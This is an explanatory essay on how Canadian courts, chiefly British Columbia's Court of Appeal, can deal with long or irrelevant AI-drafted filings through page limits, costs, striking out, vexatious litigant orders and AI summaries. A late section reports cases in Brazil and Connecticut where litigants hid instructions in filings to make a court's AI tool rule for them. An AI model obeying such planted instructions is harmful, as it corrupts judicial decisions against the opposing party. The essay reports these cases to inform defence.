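A method that gives a good estimate for 300 filings can still be useless for deciding whether one of them involved AI. In the invented table, the researchers know that about 100 of the 300 filings involved AI, but not which 100. At the middle setting, 10 of the 90 filings with high scores do not come from AI users, compared with 120 of 220 at the loose setting. A judge who runs a single document through an online detector will not know which of these settings the detector resembles.

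Detectors could also mistakenly give a high AI score to someone who writes careful, formal English as a second language, and a low one to someone who asks a chatbot to make the text sound more natural. Stanford researchers expect detection to become harder as AI companies train their models to imitate human style.

A judge would learn little even from a correct answer. In Cohen-Sasson's study, about 39 percent of the closed cases with AI-flagged complaints did not end in dismissal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the *Detection Objection* study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality." If a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara now have signs of AI, a judge who distrusted every such document would be distrusting a large part of the legal profession.

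A judge who suspects that a litigant used AI has good reason to check the citations and to look closely at whether each case supports the point. The suspicion doesn't help the judge decide whether an argument is relevant, because that requires comparing the argument with the issues in the case, whether or not AI wrote it.

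## What a court may do with an irrelevant or excessive filing

The British Columbia Court of Appeal's Act and Rules let the registrar and the judges limit a document's length, narrow the issues, dismiss a hopeless appeal or order the loser to pay costs. Each power has its own conditions, and neither text bans irrelevant arguments as such. Both took effect in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, so their drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

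### Filing rules and page limits

Section 7.3 of the BC Court of Appeal's *Registrar's Filing Directive* (2022), the court's instruction to litigants about AI, makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they file but not for its relevance. The section specifies no penalty, but the court told *Canadian Lawyer* that people who file inaccurate AI-generated material face its usual remedies for misconduct, including costs orders.

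The BC Court of Appeal separately limits written argument to 10 pages in an application for permission to appeal or for a stay. The court's *Paper Filing Completion Instructions* allow 15 pages when someone combines the two requests, and 5 or 10 pages for a response. The registrar could refuse the 60-page argument from the worked example if a litigant filed it with one of these applications.

A BC Court of Appeal practice directive also limits the hearing of a chambers application to 30 minutes, shared between the two sides, unless the registry directs otherwise. Practice directives do not have the force of the Act and Rules, but the court expects litigants to follow them or show a good reason for not doing so.

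Judges can relax the page limits for complicated cases. In appeals over a national class action about opioids, the court allowed each side 195 pages of factums after the defendants asked for nearly 300, according to Law360 Canada's *B.C. Court of Appeal caps opioid appeal factums at 195 pages*.

A page limit is easy to enforce, but a chatbot can fill 10 pages with irrelevant argument as easily as 60, and a limit on each document doesn't limit how many applications a litigant makes. The evidence can also be much longer than the argument, and the filing directive requires parties to ask the registrar for directions only when an appeal involves more than 4,000 pages of material.

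### Caution, disclosure or certification

By Canadian Lawyer's count, 21 Canadian courts had published guidance on AI for lawyers and litigants by June 2026. (These are not the same 21 courts that answered its survey.) Most of the guidance takes one of three approaches:

| Approach | Example | What the litigant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Alberta's three courts, since 2023 | Take care, rely on credible sources and keep a human involved |
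| Disclosure | Manitoba Court of King's Bench, since 2023 | Say in the document how they used AI |
| Certification | Ontario's civil rules | Include a signed statement that the authorities cited in a factum are authentic |

Cautionary notices are the gentlest option and the hardest to enforce. In *AI Use in Appeal Proceedings* (2025), which is more specific than most, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal expects references to case law and statutes to come from established legal databases. That would stop a litigant from relying on a case that exists only in a chatbot's answer.

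Disclosure rules give the judge some information about how a document was produced. Glenn Joyal, chief justice of the Manitoba Court of King's Bench, justified his court's rule by citing concerns about the reliability and accuracy of AI-generated information, according to Law360's *SCC considers possible practice direction on use of AI in top court*. Critics quoted in Mondaq's *Landmark decision about hallucinated legal authorities in BC signals caution* worry that such rules could expose confidential lawyer-client communications, and think the rules are unnecessary because lawyers already have professional duties.

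For a self-represented litigant, the bigger worry is that a judge will think less of a document if its author admits using AI. Torys' *Is AI judging me?* notes that the Federal Court, which requires a declaration, has said it will not draw a negative conclusion from AI use alone. Even so, honest litigants attract extra attention that those who ignore the rule usually escape, because detectors are too unreliable to prove they used AI.

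British Columbia's Provincial Court requires litigants to disclose the extent of their AI use only if a judge asks. Refusing to answer can lead to a costs order, an adjournment, dismissal of the case or contempt proceedings.

Certification makes more sense than disclosure for preventing invented cases, because the person signing has to look the cases up, whether or not they used AI. It also makes a false statement easier to punish. But it doesn't prevent irrelevant filings, since a litigant can truthfully certify that 40 cases are real even if none of them is relevant.

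None of the three approaches addresses whether an argument is relevant. The closest thing to a relevance rule is the Provincial Court's request that litigants link to each case and give the page or paragraph containing the legal principle they rely on. The Quebec Court of Appeal also encourages links.

In the worked example, the judge spent 4 minutes on each of 40 cases checking whether it mattered. If a paragraph number cut that to 1 minute, she would save two hours. The litigant would also have to open each judgment to find the passage, and might then drop a few cases. A chatbot can supply paragraph numbers too, but a wrong one can be spotted quickly.

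### Refusing a document or narrowing the issues

The registrar can refuse a document that breaks the filing rules. This remedy takes the least work for the court, since no judge has to read the filing. But it covers only form, and a litigant can usually fix the document and refile it.

The Rules give the registrar more control over evidence. An appeal book contains the evidence that a party's factum refers to, and it may include only what is necessary to resolve the issues. If a party objects to its contents, the registrar can order the other side to remove material or bar everyone from using the book in the appeal. This power covers appeal books, appeal records and transcripts, but not factums, which contain most of the argument. The registrar can use it only if a party applies, so the respondent has to spend money to get the excess removed.

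A justice can do much more through case management, the supervision of an appeal before the hearing. She may start it on her own initiative and conduct it in writing. She may then, without an application from anyone, simplify or isolate the issues, amend any document filed in the court, set a schedule and decide how long the hearing will last.

Of the court's powers, this one seems to fit Griffin's complaint best. If a factum raises twelve issues and only one could change the result, a justice could tell both sides months before the hearing that the court will consider only that issue. The respondent's lawyer would not have to answer the other eleven, and the division of three would not have to prepare them. Orders granting or refusing relief in a case management conference are also among the few that a litigant cannot ask a division to change, so the decision should not lead to more argument.

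The weakness of case management is that a justice must first read the long factum and understand it well enough to be sure that the other eleven issues are hopeless. One person does this reading instead of several, but that saves no work if the justice is wrong and the division has to reopen the issue.

Under British Columbia's *Court of Appeal Act* (2021), the court can also limit the time for a hearing or for one person's argument, either generally or on a particular issue. It can hold the hearing in writing or decide a matter without a hearing. A justice deciding a matter alone has the same powers. The legislature had therefore already authorised the court to refuse litigants an "unlimited audience", as Griffin did.

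### Striking out and summary dismissal

Striking out a document means removing all or part of it from the case. At the Court of Appeal, a party can apply to strike part of a factum with at least seven business days' notice. But unless a justice or the registrar orders otherwise, the court hears the application together with the appeal. By then the judges have probably read the disputed part, and the respondent has had to prepare an answer in case the application fails.

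Striking is more useful in the trial court, where Rule 9-5 of the Supreme Court Civil Rules allows a judge to strike a pleading at any stage. The grounds include that the pleading discloses no reasonable claim or is unnecessary, frivolous or vexatious. A judge could strike pages of irrelevant case summaries as unnecessary even if the claim itself deserved a trial.

In *Ma v. Dai* (2024), the defendants asked the BC Supreme Court to strike the claims against them, and the judge also had to consider whether to let the plaintiff amend them. Allowing amendments is fair to people who have a real claim but pleaded it badly. However, a litigant with a chatbot can turn a judge's criticism into a new draft the same day, and the new draft may be longer.

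Summary dismissal ends an appeal without the full process, and the respondent does not have to request it. A justice or the registrar may refer an appeal to a division if it appears frivolous or vexatious, or if the court can otherwise dismiss it summarily. The division may dismiss all or part of the appeal, but must first let the appellant make written submissions or otherwise respond.

The procedure works well for an appeal with an obvious fatal defect, such as a challenge to an order the court has no power to review. It works less well when the defect lies somewhere in 60 pages of argument. Mondaq's *Yang v Shi 2022 BCCA 317*, a commentary on an early ruling about the procedure, predicted that the court would usually still need full written and oral argument to decide whether a trial judge had made an error. An appeal can also deserve a hearing even if a filing in it is irrelevant. If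 one argument out of twelve is good, the court can dismiss the rest of the appeal, but it must first work out which argument is the good one.

Trial courts elsewhere in Canada have tried to act sooner. Ontario introduced a rule in 2014 that lets a judge dismiss a plainly frivolous case at the start, and Alberta adopted a similar procedure in 2018. Mondaq's *An Alberta Response To The Rise In Vexatious And Abusive Litigation* explains that defendants previously had to go through long and expensive cases to get rid of abusive claims. These procedures suit documents that are abusive on their face, but a well-organised AI-generated claim may look respectable until somebody checks it.

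### Security for costs

An appellant who seems unlikely to pay the respondent's costs may have to deposit money before the appeal goes ahead. A single justice decides the amount. Justices usually consider the appellant's means, the merits of the appeal, when the respondent applied, and whether the respondent could otherwise collect its costs. If the appellant does not make the deposit, a justice may dismiss the appeal as abandoned. The Act exempts appeals by the government.

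An order to pay security can stop a hopeless appeal, but not always quickly. In *Ma v. Wu* (2025), a justice of the BC Court of Appeal gave the appellant until 23 August 2024 to pay security. Eight months later he had paid nothing, and a second justice dismissed his appeal in May 2025. He then asked a division of the court to review the dismissal.

An order to post money does not always stop a person from filing again. In the BC Court of Appeal's *Dempsey v. Pagefreezer Software Inc* (2023), a justice ordered Dempsey to post $8,500 within 30 days. He did not, and the court treated the appeal as abandoned. The same thing happened to his next appeal. He then asked for more time to bring another appeal, from an order that had struck out his claim and declared him a vexatious litigant in the trial court.

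Security protects the respondent's money and has little to do with what the filing says. A wealthy litigant can pay the deposit and still file as much irrelevant argument as the page limits allow. The requirement may also cause a poor litigant to lose an appeal with some merit because they can't pay.

### Whether a costs order deters someone who cannot pay

The loser of an appeal normally pays ordinary costs, which are based on a table in the Rules that gives each task a number of units. In a matter of ordinary complexity, a unit is worth $110. Preparing an application counts as 5 units, or $550, and attending the hearing counts as another 5.

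These amounts do not change with the length of the other side's document. In the worked example, the opposing lawyer's work cost about $1,030 for the 10-page argument and $3,800 for the 60-page one. If either argument supported an application and the respondent won, the ordinary award for preparation would be $550. The respondent would be about $480 out of pocket for the shorter argument and $3,250 for the longer one. The scale is more flexible for factums, for which the registrar can allow 10 to 50 units, or $1,100 to $5,500.

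A justice can order "increased costs" when the ordinary scale would produce an unjust result. These are normally half of what special costs would be, so if the registrar accepted the whole $3,800 as reasonable, the respondent would get $1,900. When assessing special costs, the registrar considers, among other things, whether someone's conduct lengthened the case unnecessarily. The registrar or a justice may also take into account that a party raised costs by putting unnecessary evidence in an appeal book.

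A justice may also order a lawyer to personally pay costs that the lawyer wasted through delay, neglect or some other fault. Alberta's rule allows this only for serious misconduct. Cook reports that the Alberta Court of Appeal still used the rule in *Saroya v. Reddy*, a 2026 case in which a contractor had used AI to draft the lawyer's factum.

These distinctions may not matter to a self-represented litigant with no money. The winner can file the registrar's certificate of costs in the Supreme Court of British Columbia and enforce it like a judgment for a debt, but someone with no savings, property or regular income has little to seize, so further costs orders have little effect on them. The threat of costs should deter a litigant who owns a house much more, provided they know about it before they use a chatbot to write another application.

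Dempsey's repeated appeals fit this argument but do not prove it. He may have had the money and refused to pay. His case also provides no evidence about people who gave up after their first costs order, who leave no later rulings to find.

Small fees could deter more than large costs orders, because the litigant has to pay them in advance. The schedule to the Rules sets a fee of $200 for a notice of appeal and $80 for most applications to a justice. To have them waived, a litigant must show undue hardship, and a justice must find that the appeal is not frivolous, abusive or bound to fail. A poor litigant with a hopeless appeal may therefore have to pay the $200, while one who can afford the fee faces no such check on the merits. Waiver requests also take up a justice's time, and the litigant can seek a review of a refusal.

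Even if the litigant pays a costs order in full, the money goes to the other party and does not make up for the hours the judges spent reading.

### Vexatious litigant orders

A vexatious litigant order requires someone who has abused the courts to get permission before starting or continuing a case. The Court of Appeal can make one if a person has "habitually, persistently and without reasonable cause" brought or continued vexatious proceedings in British Columbia's courts. A single justice may make the order without anyone asking, but must first give the person a chance to respond.

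Under section 18 of British Columbia's *Supreme Court Act* (1996), the trial court, unlike the Court of Appeal, can make the order only if somebody applies for it. Its order can cover new cases in any court, while the Court of Appeal's order covers only appeals and requests for permission to appeal there.

Requiring litigants declared vexatious to get leave before filing mainly benefits the other side. According to the BC Supreme Court's *Process for Leave Applications by Litigants Declared Vexatious*, the litigant submits the document they want to file with a copy of the order against them, and does not have to notify anyone else. A judge still has to look at the document, but the other party does not have to hire a lawyer to answer it unless the judge allows the filing.

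Griffin herself used this power in June 2023, when she declared a man named Dick and two related companies vexatious in the Court of Appeal, according to the BC Supreme Court's decision in *Dick v. Streifel* (2024). The trial court had already made an order against him in December 2017, and it was still dealing with him in 2024. Such an order can reduce the work a litigant causes for others, but it may not end it.

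A vexatious litigant order usually comes late, because the court needs a history of abuse. Canadian Lawyer's *Repeated filing of the same case warrants issuance of vexatious litigant order* describes a British Columbia appeal in which the court refused to waive the appellant's fees, placed the appeal on its inactive list and declined to revive it. The appellant was asking for a review of the dismissal when the respondent sought the order. According to Matthews, Justice David Stratas of the Federal Court of Appeal has complained that parties often wait months or years before applying, while frivolous cases take up the court's time.

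AI makes it harder to decide when to make an order against a vexatious litigant, because a litigant can now file in a month what might once have taken years. A large volume of paper does not by itself show a habit of vexatious litigation, so somebody who files one enormous, irrelevant argument in their only appeal should not receive such an order.

A court has a much stronger reason to act when a litigant deceives it than when a litigant files irrelevant material in good faith and misleads nobody. In *Arbuckle*, where the father had filed AI-made transcripts under a false certification, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal gave his misconduct more weight than any other factor, according to a passage quoted in LIANS's *AI assisted court materials and self reps*.

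### How short a judge's reasons can be

If none of these powers disposes of an irrelevant argument, a judge must rule on it. Griffin wrote that judges will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Three Supreme Court of Canada rulings largely support her.

*R. v. Sheppard* (2002) concerned a Newfoundland judge who convicted a man of possessing stolen windows and gave his reasons in a single sentence. He said he had considered the testimony, the burden of proof and the credibility of the witnesses, but he did not say which evidence he believed or why. Justice Ian Binnie wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada that a judge makes an error of law when the reasons are so deficient that an appeal court cannot properly review the decision. Even sparse reasons may be enough if the basis for the result is clear from the record.

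*F.H. v. McDougall* (2008) applied similar thinking to a civil case from British Columbia, in which a former residential school student had sued a supervisor for sexual assault. A judge's reasons should tell the losing party why they lost, let them consider an appeal, and show the public that the court did justice. But Justice Marshall Rothstein wrote that an appeal court cannot intervene merely because it thinks the trial judge explained herself poorly. Judges also do not have to discuss settled or undisputed matters.

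Another 2008 decision, *R. v. Walker*, gives the most useful test for an AI-generated filing. A court's reasons are sufficient if they respond to the live issues in the case and the parties' key arguments. An issue is live if the answer could affect the result, regardless of how much a litigant writes about it.

In an invented example, a trial judge dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff started it after the two-year time limit. The plaintiff appeals with a factum that discusses fiduciary duty, an American commercial code and the honour of the court. An appeal judge might write:

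> The only issue is whether the judge was wrong to find that the claim was late. The appellant says he learned of his loss in 2023. The judge found that he learned of it from a letter he received in 2020, and the appellant has shown no error in that finding. His other arguments could not change the result, because they do not affect when the time limit began. The appeal is dismissed.

These five sentences identify the issue, deal with the appellant's best point and explain why the rest does not matter. They leave out American commercial law, which the judge did not need to explain to him. If she had written only that she had read the material and found no merit in it, the appellant would not know why he had lost, and her reasons would closely resemble those in *Sheppard*.

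Now suppose that page 19 of the factum says the letter went to an old address and cites evidence for this. That argument could change the result because it challenges the finding about 2020. If the judge dismisses the whole factum as irrelevant, she has failed to answer a key argument on a disputed issue, and a higher court might send the case back. The plaintiff would have a good ground of appeal even if a chatbot wrote page 19 and the other pages were worthless.

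The Court of Appeal already gives short explanations in cases with no apparent connection to AI. In *Perry v. General Motors of Canada* (2026), it ruled on the day of the hearing. According to its summary, the court refused permission to appeal because granting it was not in the interests of justice, particularly since the proposed grounds had very little merit. Two related applications therefore failed, so the court did not have to discuss each at length.

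Short reasons of this kind save writing time, but the judge still has to read the filing. She cannot safely call eleven arguments irrelevant until she understands them well enough to know that none is like page 19. In the worked example, the judge spent all 325 minutes reading and checking, so shorter reasons would not have saved any of that time.

Quebec's courts do not let judges use AI to write the long explanations they have no time for. Their 2026 guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, but not for legal reasoning or for drafting reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). Judges of British Columbia's Court of Appeal follow the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which do not allow them to delegate their decision-making power. The Council released an updated version in October (Salyzyn, 2026, *Summarize This?*).

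### The right to be heard

A party has a right to know the case against them and to have a fair chance to answer it before a judge decides, but not to as much hearing time as they would like. Even when the court suspects a litigant of abuse, the Act requires an opportunity to respond before a summary dismissal or a vexatious litigant order. The Act allows the court to take that response in writing in both situations.

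Griffin's warning is consistent with this if a judge reads the filing, limits oral argument to the issues that matter and keeps the explanation short. It would be much harder to justify a judge's decision to stop reading because the prose sounded like ChatGPT. The Act lets a justice refuse to hear a party only if that party has failed to comply with the Act, the Rules, or an order or direction. Neither using AI nor making a bad argument within the page limit is such a failure.

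Cutting someone off can be unfair even when the judge has good reason to be impatient. If the only issue is a time limit and a self-represented litigant spends 12 of his 15 minutes on fiduciary duty, he may never reach the letter that went to the wrong address. The judge can prevent this by telling him the issue at the start and asking what he has to say about it. If he then returns to fiduciary duty, he has still had a chance to address the time limit.

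A litigant's options for challenging reasons that are too short depend on who gave them. A litigant can appeal a decision of the province's trial court to the Court of Appeal, though some orders require permission. If a single appeal justice made the order, the litigant usually has seven days to ask a division of the court to change it. After a division rules, the litigant can turn only to the Supreme Court of Canada, which does not normally explain why it refuses permission to appeal. In *Abadian v. Sewell* (2026), it dismissed one such request from British Columbia, with costs, in a single sentence.

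## Access to justice for the litigant who uses AI and for everyone waiting

Mach reported that Griffin treated irrelevant AI-generated filings as a problem of access to justice for the broader public, who need the same judges. People who defend litigants' use of chatbots also argue from access to justice, but their concern is for those who can't afford a lawyer.

### The litigant with no other help

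In 2025 a mother appealed to the Alberta Court of Appeal over a parenting order. She had been litigating against her daughter's father for more than five years and, after three lawyers, was representing herself. Her factum cited three authorities that did not exist, and she admitted at the hearing that an AI tool had produced them. The court dismissed her appeal, ordered her to pay $500 in costs and warned that self-represented litigants could expect larger penalties in future.

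Jason Ward tells her story in CBA National's *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI* (2026). He argues that courts tell people like her to verify their authorities and penalise them when they don't, but give them no reliable place to ask questions. He calls a chatbot "the only help that answers at midnight and costs nothing."

Since April 2024, the National Self-Represented Litigants Project (NSRLP) has asked people who come to its website for resources whether they use AI to represent themselves. By June 2026, 51.4 percent had said yes, its executive director, Jennifer Leitch, told Mach. She suspects that some don't realise their tool counts as AI, which would make the figure too low. The figure could also be too high, because people who look for legal help online may use chatbots more than those who don't.

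Judges also see benefits. Paquette, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said that many self-represented litigants' filings are now clearer and better organised, and called this "not a trivial benefit". Hinkley, the Alberta judge, said that "the format gap has closed", meaning that these litigants' affidavits and applications now look the way they should.

Strict treatment of AI mistakes mainly affects these litigants, even if the rule applies to everyone. A bank's lawyer may use a similar tool, but she reads the cases before filing, so Ward expects her to catch most errors. The mother's errors reached the judges. A court that distrusted AI-written text in general would worsen the imbalance, because the mother would lose her only help while the bank still had its lawyer.

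Ward overstates when he writes that the policy consists only of warnings and penalties. The British Columbia Court of Appeal, for example, also refers people to volunteer lawyers. But few of them get a volunteer lawyer to represent them before the court, so his description is close to the truth for most of them.

### The people waiting

The invented numbers from the worked example also show how a few long filings can delay everyone else. Suppose a judge has 30 hours a week to prepare cases, and 21 new cases arrive each week, all with 10-page arguments that take her 85 minutes each. She keeps up. Then one litigant in five switches to the 60-page version, which takes 325 minutes. The average rises to 133 minutes, and she finishes only 13 or 14 cases a week. After ten weeks, about 75 cases are waiting, which is more than five weeks of work, and most of the litigants waiting filed short arguments.

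If she skims each long argument in 115 minutes, she gets through almost 20 cases a week. That removes most of the delay, but she risks missing a good point.

Many of the people waiting also have no lawyer, and neither do some respondents. In a family appeal, a mother without a lawyer may have to answer 60 pages that her former husband wrote with AI in ten minutes. Shirley Smiley, legal counsel at the British Columbia Court of Appeal, told Mach that extra applications with very little chance of success burden the court and the other side "without improving access to justice outcomes".

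Paquette sees this when she decides whether people her court has declared vexatious may start new cases. Their requests have become noticeably longer and more sophisticated. She estimates that AI multiplies the time such litigants can waste by ten, though she probably doesn't mean the number literally.

Better formatting does little to offset this if the argument is no better. Hinkley finds that self-represented litigants understand their cases about as well as before but are now harder to talk out of a bad argument. Reading their material "used to be one job", he said, but now he also has to check whether the authorities they cite exist and support their arguments.

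Both litigants with chatbots and lawyers can waste court time, so a court that worried only about AI would miss part of the problem. A prize essay from the Canadian Bar Association describes lawyers who drag out the scheduling of motions to pressure the other side into settling. Someone who cancels a slot at the last minute takes up time that another litigant could have used.

### Where the two arguments conflict

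Much of the disagreement goes away if the court considers whether an argument is relevant and ignores who or what wrote it. A short chatbot-written argument on the right issue takes no more of the judge's time than a short one written by a person, so the people waiting have no reason to object to it. A litigant whose appeal depends on a time limit loses nothing if the judge spends little time on eight pages about fiduciary duty.

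Some conflict remains, because people without legal training often can't tell which arguments are relevant. Even if courts apply a relevance rule equally to everyone, it will mostly catch self-represented litigants, whether or not they used AI. Hinkley told Mach that these litigants most need to know whether their point is correct, and that this was a problem long before chatbots.

Brief reasons are also harder for litigants without lawyers to understand. A lawyer who reads that her client's argument "does not affect when the time limit began" knows what went wrong, but a layperson may ask a chatbot to explain the sentence and learn that he can apply for a review.

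The best time to tell a litigant that an argument is irrelevant is before they file it. An early warning saves the judge's time and the other side's money, and it spares the litigant a penalty. But it is hard to find a person or tool to give that warning.

### Help before filing

Ward wants courts to give litigants an AI tool that the courts govern and that answers only within set limits. Courts have begun to build such tools for their own use. He notes that a chatbot called Amicus answers staff questions about registry procedures at the Federal Court of Appeal. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that a few judges in the United States are exploring AI guidance for self-represented litigants.

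The evidence that a public tool would work is indirect. A tool limited to a court's rules, its forms and a database of real judgments should invent fewer cases than an open chatbot, and it could give people the right deadline. Irrelevant arguments are a harder problem because the tool has to get the facts from the litigant to spot them, which even the best model in Zhang and colleagues' test did poorly.

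The second difficulty is that the court must stay neutral. If its tool tells an appellant that her fraud argument is hopeless, the court has advised one party on the merits before hearing the case. If the tool is wrong, she may drop an argument that would have won. A more limited tool could ask her which finding she thinks is mistaken and where the evidence is, without judging her answer. Answering those questions might lead some people to leave out irrelevant material, such as the American commercial code.

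Guidance can help litigants even without a chatbot. About two-thirds of Canadian courts and tribunals have no AI policy, and Law360 Canada recommends that they adopt guidance that teaches people as well as warning them. It also recommends that courts that require disclosure of AI use promise not to hold it against anyone. CanLII, whose site had nearly 23 million visits in 2025, is using AI to write summaries of cases and legislation in both official languages, according to the Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law*. A summary can help a litigant see that a case doesn't support her, although she still has to work out whether the case matters.

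On the website of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, people answer a series of questions that lead them to plain-language information and the right form. A form with a box for each part of a claim leaves less room for irrelevant text from a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson's American study supports this a little, since signs of AI writing rose much less in complaints on court forms than in freely written ones. But people can still use chatbots to fill in forms, and the tribunal has had to deal with invented citations too.

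Alberta requires self-represented people in many family cases to accept help. The program began in Edmonton and Calgary in December 2023 and reached Red Deer in March 2025, according to NSRLP's *The Utility of Mandatory Assistance for Self-Represented Litigants in Alberta*, a column by the student researcher Yeraz Tahtadjian. A family court counsellor, usually with a background in a field such as social work or mediation, meets the person at the start and asks what they want to achieve. The counsellor screens for safety, identifies the issues, explains the options and helps with the documents. People are exempt if they have no dependent children affected by the case or are only responding to the other side's claim. A judge can waive or postpone the requirement where there is serious violence.

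This means the litigant meets a person before producing the 60 pages. The strategy has reportedly helped more than 69,000 Albertans use services before court, but that figure doesn't show whether they filed less or got fairer results. Tahtadjian's research consisted of a literature review and a few interviews, and she warns against generalising from it. Her research raises concerns about delay, limited capacity and inconsistent practice. The obligation also applies to people without lawyers but not to those who can pay for one, which some may find paternalistic.

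Counsellors are generally not lawyers and cannot give legal advice. This limit matters more in an appeal, where someone has to identify a possible legal error, than in a parenting dispute, where the main issues are practical. The British Columbia Court of Appeal would probably need lawyers to do the counsellors' job.

Leitch would go further and create separate courts for people without lawyers. In NSRLP's *Imagining a Possible Future*, she suggests starting with family cases, many of which have no lawyer on either side. The judge could lead a problem-solving team that included social services. People with lawyers would spend less time and money waiting while a judge explained procedure to someone else. Leitch concedes that it is hard to justify reserving judges and courtrooms when both are already scarce. A simpler setting may also not be enough, because in some tribunals meant for ordinary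 people, those without lawyers often do worse than those with them.

### More judges

Mok complained about a shortage of judges for chambers applications. Lee, a lawyer who writes about the courts, blames governments for not funding enough judges, clerks and courtrooms. More judges would shorten the wait without penalising anyone.

The court may not need many more judges. Suppose 100 of the 301 civil appeals with a self-represented party in 2025 had included the 60-page argument instead of the 10-page one. By the worked example's figures, panels of three justices would have spent a total of 1,200 more hours on them. One extra judge working 1,500 hours a year would more than cover that.

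But opposing parties would still have paid their lawyers about $277,000 more to read and answer those arguments, and another judge wouldn't reduce that expense. The extra judge also wouldn't make litigants file less. If they doubled their filings the following year, the court would need yet another judge to keep up. More judges would help with the existing delays, whatever their cause, but hiring them is an expensive way to deal with documents that cost almost nothing to produce.

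### Using AI to read what AI wrote

A judge could also use AI herself. She might give a tool the 60-page argument and ask for a list of its points, the page where each appears and a line on what each cited case decided. She would then read only the pages that could affect the result. If the list let her skip 45 pages and 30 cases, she would save 210 of the 325 minutes. Law360 reports that some American judges have already tried using AI to summarise documents.

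The Quebec Superior Court has run the best-documented Canadian experiment with judges and AI. Twenty-two of its judges, about 11 percent, volunteered to use nine AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026. The court blocked web browsing and shut off the underlying model's general knowledge so that the assistants would draw on set sources such as the Civil Code. The court documented fewer than 10 hallucinations in 893 sessions, according to Canadian Lawyer.

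That is at most about 1 percent of sessions, which is good for a tool of this kind, but it counts only the errors that someone noticed and recorded. Of the judges who answered the court's survey, 84 percent said the tools were useful and did not reduce their professional autonomy. The survey's percentages are consistent with 19 respondents, so the 84 percent is probably 16 people. Respondents used AI mostly to revise their own text. Just over half used it for legal research, and the court found it unreliable on specialised questions.

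None of this shows whether AI can read a litigant's argument, because the court didn't let the volunteers test this. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) excluded using AI to summarise large texts, interpret texts or draft any part of a judgment, and the court configured the assistants to refuse such requests. A tool that can find an article of the Civil Code may still be poor at finding the one good point in a long, confused filing.

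Several judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal tested AI legal software for a few weeks, and their concerns led the court to bar judges, clerks and other staff from using it for now.

### What the new guidelines allow

On 4 September 2026, Quebec's courts published joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. A judge may use it to produce a strictly descriptive summary of who said what and in what order, but the judge alone decides what is relevant or credible, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). Judges must not give the tool their notes on a current case, or the parties' documents unless someone has checked them for hidden instructions. The guidelines do not explain how to check for these.

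Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, considers the rule on summaries unworkable. He thinks it gives up what AI does best, which is pointing out inconsistencies. A more basic problem is that nobody can reduce 60 pages to three without deciding what matters. An index listing every argument with its page number would come closer to following the rule, but would save the judge less time.

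The Quebec courts describe their guidelines on judges’ use of generative AI as recommendations in their press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The guidelines are meant particularly for the period before each court has an approved, secure tool, as the Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains. For now, judges should refrain from using generative AI when in doubt, and they remain fully responsible for any mistake. "No error can be attributed to the tool used," according to a passage quoted in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

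The Canadian Judicial Council is more encouraging. Its 2024 guidelines were meant mainly to make judges aware of the risks while they explored suitable uses. According to Mach (2026) in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, the second edition, released on 20 October 2026, encourages judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, and its appendix sorts examples into appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Macintosh Zheng welcomed the change and asked why only Bay Street, Toronto's financial and legal district, should benefit from AI.

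British Columbia's Court of Appeal follows the Council's guidelines, so this edition matters more to Griffin and her colleagues than Quebec's does. With either edition, it is still hard in practice to know when a summary is good enough to rely on.

### The point a summary leaves out

In the earlier hypothetical appeal about a time limit, an AI summary might accurately cover the many pages on fiduciary duty and American law but leave out the misdirected letter, which took up only a sentence or two on page 19. The judge would then dismiss the appeal in good faith.

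Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than invented statements. A judge can check an invented statement against the filing, but she has no sign that a true one is missing unless she reads the whole filing, which would use up the time the summary saved her.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) addresses a related problem. A lawyer who relies on a summary of a deposition, which is a witness's sworn testimony outside court, needs the facts to be right. The paper builds on methods that break a text into "nuggets", short pieces of information that a good summary should contain, and check which ones are there. This could help a court compare summarising tools before buying one. But somebody has to recognise the letter as an important nugget, and the software may miss it in a confused legal argument.

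A tired judge on her sixth long filing of the day might also miss a good argument on page 19, and a law clerk's memo can omit it as easily as a chatbot's summary can. To compare clerks with AI tools, a court could take old filings in which judges had found one good argument among many bad ones, give the filings to several of each, and count how often each found the argument. Until a court has such results, the safest use of a summary is to help the judge decide what to read first.

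### Hidden instructions and undisclosed use

Giving a court filing to an AI tool is risky because whoever wrote the filing wants to win and may try to manipulate the tool. In May 2026 a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions in a submission to make any AI tool that read it decide in their clients' favour. In August a self-represented litigant in Connecticut tried something similar. CBA National's *Evolving use and misuse* (2026) reports that Salyzyn described both cases on a Canadian Bar Association podcast.

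The trick can work because a language model receives both the judge's request and the document as text, and may treat a sentence in the document as a command. The Brazilian court's AI tool apparently flagged the attempt there, while in Connecticut the judge noticed that the pages looked odd. Both attempts failed, but a successful one would be much less likely to make the news. Courts can screen documents before an AI tool reads them, as long as they know a judge is using one.

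Salyzyn believes that a growing number of Canadian judges use AI in ways that even their colleagues may not know about. If a judge pastes a filing into a chatbot that the court hasn't approved, nobody will have screened it. She wants courts to write and publish internal policies on judges' AI use, though she recognises that judges face practical difficulties in being more open.

Mach reports that the Council's new guidelines require courts to be open about which AI tools they use, but individual judges usually don't have to disclose using AI, just as they don't have to disclose a law clerk's help. Lee objects to a similar gap in Quebec's guidelines because the losing side can't know how a judge produced the reasons. By contrast, litigants in Manitoba's Court of King's Bench must say how they used AI in their filings.

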